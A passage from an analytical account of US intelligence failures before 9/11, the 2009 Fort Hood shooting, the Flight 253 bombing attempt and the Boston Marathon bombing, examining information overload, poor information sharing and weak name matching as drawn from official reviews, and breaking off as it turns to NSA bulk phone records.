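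Five weeks later, a flight school in Minnesota called the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying who was training on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration agents arrested him on August 16 for staying in the country longer than permitted, and the Minneapolis agents suspected that he was planning a hijacking. When a headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people worked up, a supervisor there replied that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent said that this was not going to happen.

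The Radical Fundamentalist Unit handled both matters, and its chief acknowledged that nobody at headquarters had connected them. He had not seen the Phoenix memo. Unlike the CIA's system, the FBI's case system did not send documents to the people who might need them, so an analyst had to know what to search for. Many agents had blocked access to their files. The Phoenix agent did not know that in 1999 headquarters had told 24 field offices, including his own, to pay close attention to certain Islamic students in aviation training.

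FBI staff were also used to treating information as evidence for one case. The Phoenix memo was relevant to Portland because of one man. The Moussaoui investigation became an argument about whether the bureau could search his belongings. Staff in Minneapolis and at headquarters misread the surveillance law and thought they had to link Moussaoui to a "recognized" foreign power. French information connected him with Chechen rebels, so the agents spent valuable time trying to tie the Chechens to al-Qaeda.

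The memo's author was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft, and the 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot. Prompt action might have made headquarters take Moussaoui more seriously. After the attacks, British intelligence reported that he had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, and a convicted terrorist who was cooperating with the FBI recognized him from Afghanistan. The Commission thought either fact, if known earlier, would have settled the argument over the search. It also thought that news of his arrest and of a possible hijacking threat might have derailed the attacks.

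### The warnings that reached the president

The general alarm reached senior officials much better than these individual cases did. Between January 20 and September 10, 2001, the president's daily brief carried more than 40 articles related to Bin Ladin. In late June, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that the signs of a coming attack "had reached a crescendo." Two officials at the Counterterrorist Center considered resigning so they could make their fears public.

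The August 6 article in the President's Daily Brief, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US," was the 36th that year on Bin Ladin or al-Qaeda. President Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and two of the CIA analysts who prepared the article wanted to convey that the danger there was current and serious. Much of its evidence dated from 1997 to 1999, but it also mentioned recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and about 70 FBI investigations that the bureau considered related to Bin Ladin.

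Bush told the 9/11 Commission that the article was historical in nature and that he had found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and no one checked what it was based on. The National Security Council did not meet about the article. The Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers again discussed a possible attack in the United States before September 11.

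There is some evidence that the repetition made officials take the warnings less seriously. Thomas Pickard, the acting FBI director, said that after two briefings Attorney General John Ashcroft told him he did not want to hear about the threats anymore. Ashcroft denied this. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz questioned the threat reports, and some officials wondered whether they were a deception. Clarke later said that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among at least tens of thousands of warnings.

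But 40 articles in under eight months is about one every six days, which is not too much for a president to read. Officials also responded vigorously to the repeated warnings about targets overseas. The military raised its alert to the highest level in six countries, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. American officials organized operations involving 20 countries against al-Qaeda cells.

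Officials did far less at home, where they had heard far fewer repeated warnings of an attack. The August 6 article was the first that year devoted to a possible attack in the United States. Watson told the Joint Inquiry he had been 98 percent sure that the attack would come overseas. At a White House meeting on July 5, officials briefed the domestic agencies mostly on foreign threats, and attendees understood that they could not send advisories to their field staff. The repeated reports of foreign threats seem to have done more to direct officials' attention abroad than to bore them. In 1941, accurate reports about Malaya and the Philippines had similarly drawn attention away from Hawaii.

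### Overload, barriers and imagination

The evidence for overload comes largely from the people who did the work. A CIA officer told the Joint Inquiry that competent, dedicated people make mistakes when they are "simply overwhelmed." The 9/11 Commission also sympathized with officers who were "drowning in information." A few more experienced analysts with time to think would probably have made some difference.

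However, the Commission's list of ten missed opportunities mostly concerns information that somebody had already read and understood at least in part. Seven of the ten involve a failure to share it. At a meeting in New York in June 2001, for example, FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing asked a CIA analyst about photographs of the Malaysia gathering. He knew about al-Mihdhar's visa and al-Hazmi's trip to Los Angeles but volunteered nothing because he believed he had no authority to answer their questions about CIA information, a problem that fewer intercepts would not have solved.

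The failure to connect reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, is even harder to explain by volume. In June 2001 a source said he was recruiting people to go to the United States and carry out terrorist activity for Bin Ladin. On August 28 a cable reported that his nickname was Mukhtar, a name CIA analysts had been seeing since April in connection with possible plots. No one connected the cable to those earlier reports. The CIA Office of Inspector General noted that the reporting on Mohammed "was not voluminous." The Counterterrorist Center had assigned his case to a branch that tracked down fugitives, so no unit was responsible for working out what he was planning.

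Barriers to sharing also made the shortage of analysts worse. In 2000 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, offered the center help from its nearly two dozen analysts in return for more access to information. The center declined because it wanted to protect its sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had much the same experience. The Joint Inquiry described real budget problems, but these extra analysts were already on another agency's payroll.

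The 9/11 Commission identified four kinds of failure, listing imagination first, followed by policy, capabilities and management. Calling it a failure of imagination is slightly misleading, because several people did imagine something like the attack. In August 1999 FAA analysts listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios but thought it a last resort, since it would give al-Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but rejected it as too unrealistic. Similarly, Martin and Bellinger had described a surprise air raid on Hawaii nine months before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

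After Pearl Harbor, American agencies developed a routine for anticipating surprise attacks. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would appear beforehand, ask collectors to watch for them, and prepare defenses. The Commission's more practical complaint was that the Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. The Commission believed that if the Center had, it would soon have seen that al-Qaeda lacked a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, and that flight training was therefore a sign to watch for. The NSA alone had almost 200,000 items on its list, yet the intelligence agencies had set no requirement to watch for suspected terrorists learning to fly airliners. When an item headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" reached Tenet on August 23, he saw no connection to al-Qaeda.

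This explanation accounts for why the two flight-school cases had so little effect, although people at headquarters had read about both. It does less to explain the watchlisting failure, because CIA officers had standing instructions to report suspected terrorists and could follow them without any new idea about airplanes. The main problem there was that everyone could assume someone else had done it. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, told the Commission that everyone involved had been responsible for following the two men. The head of the al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what should happen.

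The same agencies had done better in December 1999, when they feared attacks around the millennium. All of them, even the FBI, shared information widely, and some of it reached local police and airport managers who had never seen such material before. They also had some luck when a customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport, and his arrest made front pages around the country. The government coped with the extra information because senior officials were paying attention and people knew what to look for, but it could not keep up that effort for long. The head of the al-Qaeda unit thought his overworked staff might have relaxed after the alert, in the same weeks of January 2000 when they lost track of al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi.

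## The Fort Hood shooting, 2009

On November 5, 2009, Nidal Hasan, an Army major and psychiatrist, opened fire at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas, killing thirteen people and wounding more than thirty. Between December 2008 and June 2009, he had written sixteen messages to Anwar al-Aulaqi, a radical cleric in Yemen, and Aulaqi had written back twice. Two FBI employees in San Diego had read all eighteen messages. The messages were in English, so they did not need translation, which had delayed so much material in 2001.

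The FBI's director asked William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA, to investigate how the bureau had handled the messages. The Webster Commission interviewed everyone who had dealt with them, tried out the FBI's computer systems, and issued its final report in 2012. John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, led another panel that reviewed the case and the attempted bombing of an airliner in December 2009.

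### How the first message stood out

Aulaqi was born in New Mexico and was an imam in San Diego in the late 1990s. The FBI's San Diego office first investigated him then, and took over his case again in 2006, after he had moved to Yemen. A Joint Terrorism Task Force, in which FBI staff work alongside officers on loan from other agencies, handled the case. From about March 2008, an agent and an analyst on the task force read the communications the FBI acquired in the case.

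Aulaqi's website had a "Contact the Sheikh" page that forwarded visitors' messages to his email account. He was popular with English-speaking Muslims and answered everyday questions on subjects such as divorce and fasting during Ramadan. The agent and the analyst mainly wanted intelligence about Aulaqi himself, and the agent called finding other people of interest a "fringe benefit."

In a message on December 17, 2008, Hasan asked whether Aulaqi would consider Muslim soldiers who had killed other American soldiers to be martyrs if they died. The analyst showed the message to the agent, who marked it as a "Product of Interest," traced it to northern Virginia and asked military officers on the task force whether the sender was a soldier. One of them checked Defense Department databases and told him two days later that Hasan was not in the military. On January 7, after more checks, the same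 officer found an Army officer named Nidal Malik Hasan at Walter Reed Army Medical Center in Washington.

The task force officer misread "Comm Officer" in Hasan's record, which meant commissioned officer, as communications officer. The agent then worried that Hasan might have access to intelligence reports and learn of the investigation. Instead of issuing a report that could have alerted senior Defense Department officials, he sent a lead to the FBI's Washington field office.

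Before sending the lead, the agent searched for a reply from Aulaqi and found a second message from Hasan, dated January 1, which praised Iran's government for speaking openly. The agent had read this message days earlier and marked it as of no interest. After seeing it next to the first one, he included both in the lead. Over the next five months, nobody in the FBI looked at Hasan's messages side by side again.

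### What the two readers had to get through

Between Hasan's first message and his last, on June 16, 2009, the agent and the analyst reviewed 7,143 documents in the Aulaqi case, or 65 to 70 per working day. In some stretches they averaged as many as 132 per day. The agent spent about three hours a day on the reading, and the analyst spent about 40 percent of his time on the investigation. About one document in 400 was a message between Hasan and Aulaqi.

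The analyst called this a "crushing volume." On an average day it was probably manageable. In a 2008 exercise that the Webster Commission cites, volunteers, mostly law students, judged the relevance of about 21.5 documents an hour. At that rate, 65 documents would take about three hours, but 132 would take more than six. The San Diego readers also had more to decide about each item, including whether it needed translation and whether it might be a confidential exchange between a lawyer and a client. They may well have skimmed on the busiest days. Both men tried to read every item but did not always manage it, and nobody else checked their decisions.

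The software made it hard to see how one message related to another. The FBI had built its Data Warehouse System in 2001 to record individual communications, but over the years came to use it to store large collections it was not designed to handle. In January 2009 the system could not automatically link a new message to earlier ones from the same person. A reader had to remember the name, find it in his own notes or think to run a search. The agent relied on memory and notes, while the analyst kept a spreadsheet. Neither wrote down Hasan's name or address, because they considered him Washington's responsibility.

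Searches of the system were also unreliable. When the Webster Commission ran a full-text search for Hasan's email address, it got only nine of the eighteen messages, although the address appeared in every one. The software did not recognize the address in messages sent through the website because other characters came directly before and after it. A separate search by participant found all eighteen. The FBI had no formal training program for the system, so people learned these quirks on the job. Test searches could take twenty seconds or longer and sometimes failed.

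The two men therefore read Hasan's later messages one at a time, without connecting them to his earlier ones. In January he defended Hamas's rocket attacks on Israel. In February he offered Aulaqi money and help, and Aulaqi replied. On February 22 Hasan wrote that he had joined the US military at 17 and trained as a psychiatrist. The lead had left uncertain whether the sender was the Army officer at Walter Reed. This message should have settled that, but the analyst marked it as of no interest. On March 7 Hasan asked Aulaqi to keep his contact details "in case you find me useful."

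On May 31 Hasan described a speaker's defense of suicide bombing and added that the logic seemed to make sense to him. The agent dismissed this message because he thought Hasan was reporting someone else's opinion. The Webster Commission said that with hindsight it might disagree with some of these decisions, but it would not judge whether they were reasonable without considering the nearly 20,000 other documents the men had read since March 2008.

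### Five months in Washington

San Diego had sent its lead as a "Routine Discretionary Action," which left Washington to decide what to do, if anything. A supervisor there read and assigned it on about February 25, nearly 50 days after it arrived. His office had been dealing with threats to President Obama's inauguration, but the Webster Commission did not accept this as an excuse for the delay.

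The supervisor assigned the lead to a task force officer from the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, a Defense Department agency, and left a paper copy on his chair. The officer read it on May 27, ninety days later. The FBI had no written deadline for routine leads, but supervisors reviewed files every quarter, so the informal limit was ninety days. The officer could not remember why he had waited until the last day.

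He completed the assessment in four hours. He looked up Hasan's Army records and checked his telephone number and email address in two FBI systems, where he found only San Diego's lead. He did not search the database that held the messages because he did not know it existed. Winter, the Webster Commission's deputy chair, told Congress in *Lessons from Fort Hood* (2012) that a search that day would have returned twelve more messages from Hasan and both of Aulaqi's replies. A full-text search would have missed some of them.

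The Army file available to the officer ran to about 65 pages and was almost entirely favorable. The Army had promoted Hasan ten days earlier, and a superior had praised his research on Islamic beliefs about military service. The officer concluded that Hasan was writing to Aulaqi as part of this research. The officer had no access to the files at Walter Reed, where Hasan's program directors had ranked him in the bottom quarter and put him on probation. *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), a report by the two leaders of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, found that an instructor and a colleague had each called Hasan a "ticking time bomb."

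The officer and his supervisor considered interviewing Hasan but decided not to. They feared that an interview would reveal that the FBI was reading Aulaqi's messages, and that word of it would reach Hasan's commanders and damage his career. FBI rules also required them to use the least intrusive method that would work. The Webster Commission found neither reason convincing. FBI agents often interview people under a pretext, and one could have approached Hasan about giving a guest lecture on his research. The rule about intrusiveness allowed a further step once the San Diego office had questioned the result.

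Washington's written response described Hasan's messages as "to date, unanswered," which had been untrue since February. The San Diego agent thought the assessment was "slim." A military officer on his task force found it so strange that he suspected Hasan was an informant for the Washington office. The agent knew the Washington supervisor but did not call him. Instead, he asked the military officer to raise the matter with the man who had done the assessment, because the two came from the same agency.

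The Washington office replied that it would look again if the San Diego office had more information or wanted something specific done. The database that San Diego's agent and analyst used every day held much more information, but neither man searched it for Hasan because Washington's reply had implied that someone there already had. The military officer recalled phoning again and being told that Washington did not interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites. His Washington counterpart did not remember the call.

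### Nobody's lead

By custom, the FBI office that receives a lead is responsible for it, but no written policy required this. San Diego followed the custom and regarded Hasan as Washington's responsibility, while Washington treated him as a minor part of San Diego's investigation of Aulaqi. As a result, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Strengthening The FBI To Prevent Domestic Terrorist Attacks*, a chapter of the same Senate report, San Diego assumed that the Washington officer could and would search the database. The officer assumed that San Diego would send him anything new.

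The man assessing Hasan therefore did not see his new messages, which went to people who were not assessing him. Unclear responsibility for Hasan also helps explain why the messages were not linked. The FBI's software could not link them, but the analyst had a spreadsheet for that purpose and could have added Hasan to it in less than a minute. The analyst had no particular reason to do so if another office was handling Hasan.

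Nobody with authority over both offices settled their disagreement. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, San Diego could not have compelled Washington to take any particular step, even by sending a mandatory lead. The Webster Commission thought San Diego's agent should have gone to his own superiors, who could have taken the dispute to headquarters. He told the commission's investigators that he had not wanted to be "the heavy," and he had challenged another office's handling of a lead only once before in his career. Headquarters had received a copy of the original lead for information, but Lieberman and Collins found that the units there responsible for coordination never learned of the dispute.

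### How reliably people sort documents

The Webster Commission also considered how accurate anyone could be at this kind of work. Most of its evidence came from lawsuits, in which lawyers sort large numbers of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones. Two people sorting by coin toss would agree half the time. In the 2008 exercise of the Text Retrieval Conference, a research program, reviewers agreed with earlier reviewers of the same documents 71.3 percent of the time. When Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two new teams of lawyers re-examine 5,000 documents from a review for the telephone company Verizon, agreement was between 70 and 76 percent.

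In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers and other experienced searchers looked through 40,000 documents for those relevant to a train accident. They believed they had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents but had found about 20 percent. Many of the relevant documents referred to an "incident," a "situation" or a "problem" instead of an "accident."

The agreement figures explain little of what happened in San Diego. A reader who misses one relevant document in four should still notice at least one in a run of eighteen, and these readers did notice the first. They needed to know that the later messages came from the same man. Blair and Maron's finding is more useful for judging what would have happened if Washington had searched the database. An officer who typed in Hasan's address and got only some of the messages could not have known that there were others.

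### How much volume explains

The political scientist Zegart (2016) argues in *Lessons from Fort Hood and Asking the Right Questions in Orlando* that the FBI found the signal despite the noise, then lost it through poor coordination. This is right about the first message but less clearly right about the later ones, since someone reading only ten documents a day would have been more likely to remember the name of a soldier who had asked about killing soldiers.

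The Webster Commission is not quite consistent about workload. It lists workload among the main reasons why Washington's assessment was late, incomplete and rushed, but a few pages later it writes, "We cannot assess the role that workload played in the assessment." It inferred from the delays that the Washington squad had too much to do. In the public version, the FBI blacked out the number of leads each member handled. A backlog might explain why the lead about Hasan waited 140 days, but not why the officer thought four hours of checking was enough.

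The Webster Commission considered, for most of the FBI's later reforms, whether each would have made a difference. This is one way to separate the causes.

| Reform | Likely effect on the Hasan case, according to the Webster Commission |
|---|---|
| Abolishing discretionary leads | None; Washington would have taken the same steps |
| Automatic links between related emails | Limited; the links would have missed Hasan's first seven messages, which he sent through the website |
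| Telling the Defense Department about any assessment of its personnel | A matter of conjecture, because it depended on how the department responded |
| Extra review of the most important collections | Uncertain without better software and quality control |
| A required minimum set of checks for every assessment | Possibly significant; someone in Washington would have had to search the database |

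The FBI had written the required checks before the shooting. It sent them to its field offices on September 24, 2009, but they did not take effect until November 15, ten days after the attack.

The most promising reform would therefore have been to tell an officer to run a search, which would not have reduced the amount anyone had to read. Volume contributed to the failure in San Diego, where it made memory an unreliable way to keep track of people. The Washington officer did not know where to look because he lacked training, and no one else looked on his behalf because responsibility was unclear.

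The decision against an interview needs a different explanation, because officials in San Diego thought the first two messages justified one on their own. Part of the explanation may be the question the Washington officer considered, which was whether Hasan was "involved in terrorist activities." On the records he had seen, the answer was no. Lieberman and Collins argue, as does Zegart, that the officer should have asked whether Hasan was becoming dangerous. Zegart adds that the officer was trained to detect waste, fraud and abuse and had no serious experience of counterterrorism.

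It is far from certain that better work would have prevented the shooting. The Webster Commission searched the FBI's main databases and found no suggestion of an impending attack. Its investigators also read the 184 surviving emails that Hasan sent or received in the two weeks before the shooting, and concluded that access to them would have given no warning. The Washington supervisor, however, said in hindsight that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages.

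The Senate Homeland Security Committee is more confident. It believes that a thorough investigation would have led the FBI to interview Hasan's colleagues and connect his messages with the extreme views he had expressed at work, and that he would probably have lost his security clearance as a result. It hoped the Army would then have discharged him. But Hasan's superiors already knew about his views and had promoted him anyway, so the committee's argument depends on news of his messages to Aulaqi changing their minds. This is plausible, since writing to a suspected terrorist is harder to pass off as research than giving a provocative talk.

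### What the FBI changed

The Webster Commission made eighteen recommendations. It asked for written rules on which office is responsible for a lead, how offices should settle disputes, and how quickly they must act. Supervisors would have two weeks to assign a routine lead, and staff would normally have 90 days to complete it. Task force officers would no longer run investigations of employees of their own agencies, and would not receive leads until they had completed basic training. The commission recommended no disciplinary action, partly because staff had often had no written rules to follow.

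The Webster Commission also recommended that the FBI assign trained teams to review its largest collections, check samples of their decisions and give them time to look back over old material. It recommended software that groups documents by meaning instead of matching exact words. In one test it cited, such software found more than 95 percent of the relevant documents, compared with 51 percent for six professional reviewers. The commission did not give false alarm rates for either, so the comparison does not show how much irrelevant material the software would have returned.

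In August 2012, the head of the FBI's national security branch told Congress that the bureau agreed with the principles behind all eighteen recommendations (Giuliano, 2012, *The Report of the William Webster Commission on the FBI*). He said it had set written deadlines for leads, made the receiving office responsible for resolving them, and given a senior headquarters official the final say in disputes. He also said staff could search many databases at once and new task force officers had to take database training.

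The FBI did not accept every recommendation in full. Giuliano said it would decide case by case whether a task force officer should investigate someone from his own agency. The rules for reviewing very large collections, which would have applied most directly to the two men in San Diego, were still unfinished nearly three years after the shooting.

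## Flight 253 and the Boston Marathon bombing

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his clothes as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam neared Detroit. The bomb did not ignite properly, and other passengers overpowered him. On April 15, 2013, Tamerlan Tsarnaev and his younger brother Dzhokhar exploded two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. American officials had received a warning naming Abdulmutallab the month before his flight and one naming Tamerlan Tsarnaev two years before the marathon.

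The United States keeps a terrorist watchlist so that officials will see a warning of this kind when the person travels or applies for a visa. An agency sends the name to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which enters it in a classified database called TIDE. If the evidence is strong enough, the name goes on to the watchlist, and from there to the systems that visa and border officials use. The stricter No Fly list bars people from boarding planes. These checks depend on name matching, in which a computer compares names, birth dates and passport numbers to determine whether a traveler is the person in a record.

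### One letter and 28 databases

In November 2009, Abdulmutallab's father told American officials that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of religious extremists. The son planned to spend seven years in Yemen studying Islamic law. The father gave the officials copies of his son's passports, but he named no extremists and did not accuse his son of terrorism. Intelligence services he had already approached had told him they knew nothing against his son.

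The heavily censored *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010), by John McLaughlin's Intelligence Community Review Panel, describes what officials did next. The American embassy cabled the warning to Washington, and the NCTC opened a TIDE record. A State Department officer then checked whether Abdulmutallab had an American visa, but left one letter out of his surname and did not find the visa he had. The officer did not use the search tool's option for similar spellings or try the passport number.

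The CIA also searched for Abdulmutallab's name, but only in a system that held its own message traffic, and found nothing. An officer advised that Abdulmutallab did not meet the threshold for the watchlist, which required some sign that he was planning an attack, or had joined or supported a terrorist group. The agency drafted a report with his father's information but did not send it to other agencies until after the attempted bombing.

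Some of the missing evidence was in an earlier message that contained part of Abdulmutallab's name and linked him to Anwar al-Aulaqi, the cleric Nidal Hasan had written to. The message never reached the CIA officers handling the father's warning, and it was not in the databases that officials searched in Washington. The Intelligence Community Review Panel thought that anyone who had seen both the message and the warning would have connected them and looked more closely at Abdulmutallab.

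NCTC analysts had access to more than 28 databases, most of which required their own log-on. Analysts had to search each one in turn and then look for connections among the results. Like the FBI database in the Hasan case, many of the systems could not handle simple mistakes in a query. They also could not search for, say, people who might belong to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and hold a US visa. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting* notes that the panel did not think the problem was purely technical. Experienced officials also disagreed about what the law let them do with information about Americans such as Aulaqi.

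The watchlisting procedure made it easy for staff to assume that someone else had done the research. The CIA staff who prepared nominations assumed that the agency's regional divisions had already searched for damaging information. NCTC staff saw their main job as entering data and relied on the nominating agency for the analysis. The Terrorist Screening Center, which made the final decision, mostly judged nominations as submitted. TIDE mainly listed people whom agencies had considered for the watchlist, although many officials thought of it as the place to piece together fragments of information about a suspect.

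### Whether Abdulmutallab was lost in the noise

Borrowing Roberta Wohlstetter's vocabulary, the panel described the clues about Abdulmutallab as signals submerged in thousands of messages a day. It rejected the phrase "connect the dots" because it thought the phrase trivialized the work. The panel's description fits part of the case. One report about an associate of Aulaqi, almost certainly Abdulmutallab, gave no name or biographical details, so an analyst would have had to notice it among everything else that came in. The panel could not document that anyone followed it up. It thought such reports had either been lost in the volume or merely confirmed analysts' existing fear of an attack inside Yemen. Officials in 2001 had been similarly preoccupied with targets overseas.

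Once the father had given a name, the volume of messages mattered much less. A computer can search a million messages for a name about as well as a thousand, provided that the messages are in the database and the spelling is close enough. The Intelligence Community Review Panel noted that a search for "Umar Farouk" and "Nigeria" would have cut the reports to a manageable number. Weak matching therefore explains the failure to act on the father's warning better than overload does. Heavy workloads may have made officials hastier, but the State Department officer left a letter out of the name, and the CIA officers lacked a message that had been sent elsewhere.

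A White House review of the attempted bombing found that analysts had failed to "identify, correlate, and fuse" information the government held. The Obama administration maintained that agencies had failed to understand the intelligence, not failed to share it as they had before September 11. The Senate Intelligence Committee disagreed, according to CBS News' *Failures in Christmas Attack Mirror 9/11*, and held that some of the same systemic problems remained. Its list of fourteen points of error, reproduced in Fox News' *A look at the points of error that resulted in attempted bombing*, begins with the State Department's failure to revoke the visa and includes the CIA's failure to circulate key reporting. The committee seems to be right about sharing, since the CIA's draft report stayed in the agency for weeks.

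A better search would have given the government a reasonable chance of keeping Abdulmutallab off the plane. Finding his visa would not have been enough, because no rule required putting a man with such a record and a visa on the No Fly list. Finding his link to Aulaqi would have been more useful. The panel concluded that the intelligence was sufficient to nominate him for the list, but was less certain that the nomination would have succeeded, because agencies interpreted the criteria differently. Border officials matched the passenger list to the embassy's cable and planned to interview him when he landed in Detroit.

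Looser matching raises the hit rate, because a misspelled name can still be matched to its record, but it also raises the false alarm rate. According to the panel, more than 1.2 million people try to enter the United States each day. If a matching program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, officers would have 1,200 extra people to question every day. After the attempted bombing, agencies nominated so many people for the watchlist and issued so many warnings that the panel feared they were creating a new signal-to-noise problem.

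### The Russian warning

In March 2011 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) sent the FBI's office in Moscow a memorandum about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen who lived near Boston, and his mother. It alleged that both adhered to radical Islam and that he was preparing to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. The inspectors general of four agencies and departments later reviewed the case together and reported that the memorandum gave two possible birth dates for Tsarnaev, both wrong (OIG, 2014). The FBI's English translation spelled his surname "Tsarnayev."

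The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force in Boston opened an assessment, its lowest level of inquiry. The agent in charge searched databases, visited Tsarnaev's former college, and interviewed him and his parents. He worked out the correct spelling of Tsarnaev's name and his correct birth date. He did not speak to Tsarnaev's wife, his former girlfriend or anyone at his mosque, and he did not ask whether Tsarnaev planned to travel to Russia, although the warning was mainly about such a trip. His supervisor discussed the assessment with him and closed it on June 24, 2011, having found no link to terrorism. The FBI twice asked the FSB for more information, but the inspectors general found no sign of a reply before the bombing.

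The agent had not searched every relevant FBI system or used every available search term. The inspectors general later had those searches run and found little new, apart from some travel records for Tsarnaev's mother. The interviews the agent skipped might have been more productive. After the bombing, Tsarnaev's former girlfriend described how he had changed between 2006 and 2009, but nobody can know what she would have told the FBI in 2011.

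### Leaving and returning

The border agency's law enforcement database, TECS, ended up with two sets of alerts for Tsarnaev. On March 22, 2011, at the agent's request, a border officer on the task force created a record with the correct name and birth date and requested a closer inspection when Tsarnaev traveled. That September the FSB sent essentially the same warning to the CIA, which passed it to the NCTC in October without correcting the errors. The watchlist then generated four more TECS records, which combined two versions of his surname with two wrong birth years. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Boston* (2014), one of the new alerts instructed officers to detain him "whether or not the officer believes there is an exact match."

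In December 2011 an analyst on another FBI-led task force saw that the watchlist record and the closed assessment were about the same person. The FBI did not send the NCTC the correct details, and the House committee criticized both for this. However, the inspectors general noted that if the NCTC had learned that the FBI had closed its assessment, it might have taken Tsarnaev off the watchlist, because he was on it only under an exception to the usual standard of evidence.

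Tsarnaev flew from New York to Moscow on January 21, 2012. Three days earlier, TECS had notified the border officer on the Boston task force about the trip, and he opened the record that day. The officer probably told the FBI agent in person or with a sticky note, as was his habit, but neither man could remember and there was no email. At the airport, the system put Tsarnaev on a list of departing travelers of possible interest. Officers did not examine everyone on the list, and they did not open his file before he left.

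The public version of the House report omits the number of people on that day's list, so readers cannot determine the officers' workload. The officers ranked travelers by apparent risk. Border officials told the House Homeland Security Committee that Tsarnaev probably ranked low because he was not on the No Fly list and because the Boston task force had not contacted the airport about him. The March 2011 record included a request for closer inspection, but an officer would have seen it only by opening the record. The committee could not tell whether the airport had too few staff, but it thought the officers' guidance was a key reason they did not review every file.

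Tsarnaev came back on July 17, 2012, after six months away. By then the accurate TECS record no longer appeared on the screens of officers at passport control, because its display period had ended in March and no one had extended it. The watchlist records were still active, but the wrong spelling and birth dates kept them from matching. An officer scanned his residence card, took his photograph and fingerprints, and admitted him. The NCTC had meanwhile received data on his outbound flight under the name "Taarnaev."

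Volume is therefore a plausible explanation for what happened in January, when the computer had matched the right man but officers chose to look at others first. Weak matching and the expired display setting better explain what happened in July.

### Whether a match would have mattered

FBI officials disagreed about what they would have done if they had focused on Tsarnaev's trip. The agent told the inspectors general he would have done nothing differently, because the assessment was closed. His supervisor said he would probably have reopened it and interviewed Tsarnaev. A more senior official in Boston thought news of the travel would have "changed everything," and the FBI's representative in Moscow called it "huge."

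That autumn, Tsarnaev applied for citizenship. Immigration staff searched TECS, found the accurate record and asked the agent about him. The agent checked the FBI's case files and answered the next day, October 23, that there was "no national security concern." In this case the match succeeded and an agent who knew the relevant history considered it, but it had no effect. Tsarnaev had begun posting jihadist videos on YouTube at about that time under another display name. The inspectors general could not determine whether an online search would have identified him before February 2013.

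Boston is a weaker case than Flight 253 for the value of better searching. Good name matching in July 2012, nine months before the bombing, would probably have led an officer to take Tsarnaev aside for questioning. That could have prevented the attack only if the questioning had produced something new and the FBI had reopened a case that the responsible agent considered finished. The most incriminating material investigators later found, including bomb-making instructions, was on his computers, which the FBI could lawfully examine only in a full investigation. The decision to treat the matter as closed seems to have been more important than the volume of data or the spelling of his name.

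The official verdicts differ more in tone than in fact. The inspectors general concluded that the agencies "generally shared information and followed procedures appropriately," though they thought the trip to Russia warranted further investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Report faults FBI work before Boston Marathon attack* (2014) presented the review as a criticism of the FBI. In a letter attached to the review and quoted by Courthouse News, the NCTC's director wrote that the review had found nothing that would have exposed the plot.

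The House Homeland Security Committee was harsher, describing the uncorrected watchlist record as a failure to share information that could save lives and complaining of a "case closed" mentality. Robert Mueller, FBI director at the time of the bombing, had told Congress he did not think better procedures would have stopped the attack. The committee replied that nobody could be certain of this. It also faulted the FBI for not telling the Boston police about Tsarnaev, but the police commissioner acknowledged that his officers might not have acted differently.

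In *The FBI and the Bombing at the Boston Marathon in 2013*, Heymann (2014), a Harvard law professor and former deputy attorney general, argued that the inspectors general had been too reluctant to call anything a mistake. He allowed for hindsight but thought the FBI had misjudged the Russian tip. The FSB had predicted that Tsarnaev would go to join militants in the Caucasus, and he then spent six months in Dagestan. That trip was evidence that the FSB knew something, so it should have made the original warning more credible. Heymann wanted the FBI to keep unresolved suspicions on file in a form that new information could revive. The TECS record partly did this, but the FBI had no rule requiring it to reopen a closed assessment after a trip.

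After the bombing, the border agency added software to handle variant spellings of Russian names. It also told airport officers to review every possible watchlist match and required officers on the task forces to email the FBI about a suspect's travel.

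## Bulk phone records and what official reviews found

The warnings about Abdulmutallab and Tsarnaev identified each man by name. After September 11 the NSA also wanted to find suspects in the United States nobody had named, so it began collecting the records of nearly every call that certain American telephone companies handled. The public learned of this in June 2013, when The Guardian published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Several official reviews have since assessed how useful the records were.

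### From one number to 420,000

President Bush authorized the bulk collection of phone records in October 2001 as part of the President's Surveillance Program, which also intercepted some international calls and emails without warrants. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, renewed the collection about every ninety days under Section 215, the business records provision of the Patriot Act. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) explained the program to Congress. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that weighs counterterrorism measures against privacy. Each record gave the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of a call, but not what anyone said.

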